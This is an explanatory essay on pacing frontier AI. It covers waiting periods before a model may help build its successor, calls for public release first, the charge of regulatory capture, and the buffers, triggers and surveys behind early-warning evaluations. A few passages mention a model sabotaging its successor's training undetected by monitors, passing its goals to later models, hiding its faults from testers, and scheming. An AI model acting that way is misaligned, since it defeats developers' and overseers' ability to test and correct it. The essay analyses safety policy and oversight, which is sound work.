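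Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting time for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. Amodei calls the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the extra time let the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

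The 14-day wait starts after training, but Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview before training finished. A law with the same wording would let a company use an unfinished model for research before the wait began, unless the law also covered checkpoints.

### How much a wait slows things down

A 60-day wait delays the next model by much less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous one. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, the staff do work that would have taken *w* ÷ *s* days with the new model, so the time lost is

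delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 20 days. The table shows the delay for each generation, assuming the company doesn't finish the next model before the wait ends.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
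| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The wait has the most effect when a new model is a big improvement, which is when a delay is most useful.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reached a similar result with a more detailed calculation. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, they added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock think these waits would not achieve that.

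The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a rough estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If the dangerous period spans six generations of models, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Even that figure is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

A stronger reason for the rule is that it could give testers time to examine a model before it has any influence on its successor. Sixty days contain about 43 working days, more than twice the 20 in the EU code, while fourteen days contain only 10. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and a 28-day wait could give outside testers the full 20 working days.

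### Should the public get the model first?

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during that time. Under his amendment, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for 90 days. He doesn't want companies to release every model they train, and he accepts that they need time to build protections before a release. Releasing a filtered version would count, so Anthropic could have used Mythos for research 90 days after releasing Fable 5.

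The versions of the rule give different results for Mythos Preview. The first two rows use February 24, when internal use began, as a stand-in for the end of training, which came somewhat later.

| Rule | Clock starts | Model may help build its successor from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | February 24, 2026 | March 10 |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | February 24, 2026 | April 25 to May 25 |
| Patel's 90 days in public | June 9, 2026 | September 7 |

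Under Patel's rule, the research could have started 195 days after the staff got the model, or later if the 19 days of the withdrawal didn't count. But the rule would have changed the company's behavior, because each day the company delayed the release would have delayed its next model too.

Patel expects public use to expose faults that companies can then fix, to show governments and the public what AI can do, and to keep any one company from gaining too much power. He also argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably can't catch it sabotaging the training of its successor.

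*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a check at the release date would come too late. A model that automates AI research could pass on its own goals to later models. By the time a dangerous successor is ready for release, the developer may be under great pressure to release it, and the successor may be able to hide its faults. In a footnote, AI Futures endorses nearly the same rule as Patel, that companies should release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research. It also thinks that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release.

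The main argument against forced release is that it spreads dangerous abilities. Filters fail, and more people can look for ways around them once a model is public. AI Futures thinks biology probably favors attackers more than hacking does, but companies can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. In hacking, defenders need the same skills as attackers. Giving defenders a long head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might be the best protection there, but Patel's rule would make that expensive for the company.

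The rule would also give a company a reason to finish its filters quickly, perhaps before they were good enough, so that it could start work on its next model. A regulator could reduce this risk by starting the 90 days only after an outside tester had approved the protections, but that would introduce the approval system that opponents of regulation dislike most.

Anthropic's current position is nearly the opposite of Patel's. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to Parekh, but its own rule lets those models help with capability research after 14 days. Patel's rule would have extended the pause to that research. Even without a release, a limit on research use could keep an untrustworthy model from building its successor, if outsiders had enough access to check it.

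### Regulatory capture and the cost of waiting

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control, often by keeping out competitors. Sacks had already argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he thought safety was up to the developers and that the fears were "becoming a panic".

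Some critics who want stricter rules also distrust Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that liability should remain in full but isn't enough alone. Companies would stay responsible for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every rule. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which a company trying to write the rules in its own favor would be unlikely to request. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that liability could also make companies slower to release a model without affecting internal deployment, which harms no customer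 directly.

Sacks's charge has some merit when applied to mandatory audits and testing, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Parekh reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt, but the rules would still cover a newcomer trying to catch up.

The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the waiting period, though this depends on the wording. The rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a law would have to specify which models to compare it with. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, only the leading company has to wait, and its competitors catch up. If it is with the company's own earlier models, every company has to wait and the leader stays ahead. Lawmakers worried about capture should choose the first version, which would disadvantage Anthropic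 the most whenever it was in the lead.

A country that waits also gives its rivals time to catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If only American companies waited, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. Within the United States, where companies are a few months apart, a company that waited that long alone could lose its entire lead. This is the practical reason for Anthropic to choose 14 days while asking for a law that would require 60 to 90. Häggström rejects that reasoning on moral grounds, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

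Amodei proposes slowing Chinese companies by other means, mainly tighter controls on chip exports, and seeking a safety agreement with China's government. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Patel's version would risk more of the lead, because Chinese companies could use the released model during the 90 days when its developer could not. He suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, but that would not stop a competitor from training its own model on their answers to ordinary questions.

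## Whether early-warning tests can warn in time

A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would delay every significantly better model, dangerous or not. An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to show when a model is getting close to a dangerous ability, so that the company can hold back or protect that model in particular. The faster models improve, the less time the company has to act on a warning.

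### How a company sets up an early-warning test

Testers cannot safely run a direct test of some dangerous abilities, such as guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. They instead test an easier ability that a model should acquire first, such as explaining why a laboratory procedure failed, and set a trigger level, perhaps the average score of working biologists. The safety buffer is the gap in capability between a model that just reaches the trigger and one that has the dangerous ability. This approach assumes that models acquire abilities in the expected order, but they sometimes become good at hard things before easy ones.

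In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities during training as well as before release, and use the results to decide whether to continue. That September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. The policy included a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute so that training could safely continue while the tests were running.

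The thresholds that matter most today for the speed of progress concern AI that does AI research. OpenAI's thresholds appear in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's appear in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for automating research | Threshold for speeding it up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI |
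| OpenAI | "Critical": AI that improves itself without people, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

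Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below these levels to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reports that the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither research threshold as reached. The site estimates about a 31% chance that a crossing will be reported by the end of 2027.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts progress as doubled when one year brings the improvement that would normally take two. If computing and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The normal rate is either the one Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. The policy also requires that AI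 plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't name the tests that decide this. The company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them, and relies on analysis and argument instead.

### How big the buffer has to be

In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger level the day after a round of tests. The company finds out only in the next round, has to finish and interpret the tests, and then needs time to respond, for example by building filters or securing its computers. Models keep improving throughout, so the warning comes in time only if

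buffer ≥ rate of progress × (interval between tests + length of the test + time to respond)

If a company waits 90 days between tests, spends 21 days testing and needs 60 days to respond, the total is 171 days, or 0.47 years. These inputs are illustrative, and no company has published its own. At 15.5 AECI points a year, Anthropic's rate before November 2025, the buffer has to be 7.3 points. At the later rate of 28.8 points a year, it has to be 13.5 points.

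A company that had set its buffer at 7.3 points and kept it there would now have 92 days of warning instead of 171. Testing and responding take 81 of those, so it would have to start a new round of tests every 11 days.

| Days between tests | Days of testing | Days to respond | Buffer at 15.5 points a year | Buffer at 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 21 | 60 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 60 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
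| 90 | 21 | 14 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 14 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

Testing monthly and preparing the response in advance would more than make up for the faster progress. Preparing in advance is probably harder, because the company has to pay for protections it may not need for a while.

The formula gives a minimum, and a real buffer should be larger for three reasons. If the rate of progress doubles over a year, models gain 15.9 points in the 171 days instead of 13.5. Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 10 points wide, so a model's true ability could be about 5 points above its measured score. Finally, capability rises in jumps, so a new model that is 8 points better than the last can pass the trigger and use up much of the buffer at once, unless the company tests checkpoints during training.

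A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many index points separate any trigger from a dangerous ability. The formula shows how the buffer has to grow when progress speeds up, but not whether an existing buffer is large enough.

### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed in July

Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering its models as of July 15. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that it had not reached the threshold.

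In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because doubled progress is a sign that dangerous abilities may arrive soon, and models can cross the threshold before they have those abilities.

METR worked partly from Anthropic's own numbers, because it had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in that version than in the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative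 than "less than two".

METR and Anthropic also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident other factors had caused the 2025 acceleration, but believed AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

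The available evidence can't settle whether the true figure in July was just above or just below two. METR's interval for its later estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With a measurement this imprecise, a company should act as though it has crossed the threshold whenever it plausibly has. Taking some precautions too early is better than using up the buffer before responding. A company that responds to constant false alarms will stop taking them seriously, but an estimate of 1.97 is close enough to two to justify acting.

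Anthropic changed its position within days of the review.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Date that the August report covers |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports a speed-up of less than two |
| October 26 | In a filing for its share sale, it warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
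| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

If the July models had crossed the threshold, the determination came at least 118 days late. A rate of 28.8 points a year adds 9.3 points in that time, which is more than the buffer in the slower version of the example.

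The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This helps because, as Zinner points out, the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way METR checked past data. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

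Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, to logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, and to systematic tests of Claude's behavior. Much of this probably takes longer than the 60 days in the example. The policy also lists stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, such as a convincing case that even the best-equipped governments couldn't misuse or steal the models. Even a timely warning may not lead to these measures. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stopped alone could leave the least careful developers in front.

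There may not be much time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its October study, concludes from the study's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The 171 days in the example would then take up about half of the remaining time or more.

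### What staff surveys can and can't show

A company could get an earlier warning by asking its researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

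METR also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. In a 2025 experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't automate research. It recommended better surveys and other indicators that would change sooner.

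Staff speed should be a good early indicator, since it has to rise a long way before progress doubles. Cotra explains that progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, and that AI mainly speeds up improvements in methods. Those improvements require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods. The table applies this to a company whose progress normally comes half from computing and half from methods.

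| Researchers work faster by | Methods improve faster by | Overall progress faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

A trigger at a fourfold staff speed-up would thus go off when overall progress was 1.5 times as fast, well before it doubled. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about five in June 2026 and twelve in October, which correspond to overall progress 1.6 and 2.2 times as fast. Taken at face value, these figures put the July models below the doubling threshold and the October ones above it. But the calculation doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find, and the estimates come from the kind of survey METR distrusts. A company using staff speed as a trigger would do better to time people on similar tasks with and without its best model.

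Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding precautions. A measured speed-up in staff work would be a natural candidate.

### Two effects of a shorter wait before release

A shorter internal-to-public lag leaves less time for testing before release. A model that stays inside the company for 42 days can't go through 60 days of tests before release, even if testing starts on the first day. But a shorter lag also lets outsiders see a new ability sooner.

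For anyone who can test only public models, the lag adds to the delay in the formula. With a lag of 105 days, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the total is 276 days instead of 171, and at 28.8 points a year the buffer has to be 21.8 points. The lag has also affected judgments about acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. After METR included newer internal models, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that argument no longer worked.

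The danger determines which effect matters more. A longer lag before release helps protect against misuse by customers, but if the danger begins with internal use, as sabotage of the company's research would, a longer lag only keeps outsiders from finding out.

A company can also warn outsiders without releasing a model, as Anthropic did by describing Model 2 in its August report. Outside testers who started on the first day of wide internal use could do the same, if the company let them publish enough of what they found.

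### What should trigger a new round of tests

Many safety tests happen shortly before a model's release. On that schedule, staff would have used Mythos Preview for up to 42 days before the results were in. A model that a company never releases might not be given these tests at all.

| Event that triggers testing | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Easy to date, and comes before customers can misuse the model | The whole period of internal use |
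| A set increase in training compute | Can catch a model during training | Gains from better methods, tools and later training |
| A set number of days | Catches gradual changes to a model already in use | A big jump just after a test |
| Wide internal use | Comes before the model can affect much of the company's work | Unfinished versions used by a few people |

Compute was a natural choice in 2023, when larger training runs explained much of the improvement between models. It works poorly for the recent acceleration, which METR is confident did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's original policy partly dealt with this by counting effective compute, but that requires the company to estimate how much its methods have improved, which is close to what it wanted to measure.

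Anthropic now relies mainly on scheduled risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model that goes into use the day after that date might not be covered by a report for about seven months, during which models would improve by about 17 points. Anthropic's 30-day rule for riskier internal models doesn't close this gap, because the company decides when the 30 days start.

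The outside check has a similar weakness. Anthropic must get an external review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that the company has concluded is past the research threshold, but an outsider would want to check that conclusion too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed that report as part of its wider study of the company.

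Calendar tests work better when outsiders run them and the companies can't choose the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered February 16 to March 16, regardless of what the companies were releasing, and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview during that period.

Internal use is the best main trigger for testing for dangers that begin inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies test models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want, before internal use and share the findings with selected staff and government agencies. It draws on other industries, including new chemicals, where regulation begins before a sale. In the United States, a company generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical, though small amounts for research are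 exempt.

Anthropic has started to review models before deploying them internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the process. But one test on the first day isn't enough, since internal models keep changing. A sensible rule would require tests before wide internal use and every month or so while the model is in use, with an extra check during unusually large training runs.

A warning during development can work. *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from X-Risk Daily, reports that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and hacking. The newsletter describes the model as having crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after the announcement. If it had tested the model only at release, that work would have continued for weeks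 before the test. The case is less reassuring about the time to respond, because 27 days is less than half of the 60 in the example.

### Benchmarks that have become too easy

Testing more often doesn't help once a benchmark is saturated, with the best models scoring close to 100%.

Under a common way of modeling test scores, a gain in ability that raises an AI model's benchmark score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% to only 98%. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score of 95% by about 2 points, so a single run might not reveal the improvement.

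This matters especially for a threshold based on the rate of progress, because scores rise more slowly as a benchmark saturates, and progress can appear to slow down just when it is speeding up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. They tested public models, so the problem is probably worse for the stronger models inside the companies.

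Warnings can also come late because a test saturates, which needs a different remedy. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a much harder ability, but a near-perfect score does not rule that ability out. A company should therefore treat saturation as a trigger for precautions and keep them in place until it has a harder test that the model fails. It should also track quantities without a ceiling, such as how long its researchers take to reach a given result, because any benchmark of fixed tasks will eventually become too easy.
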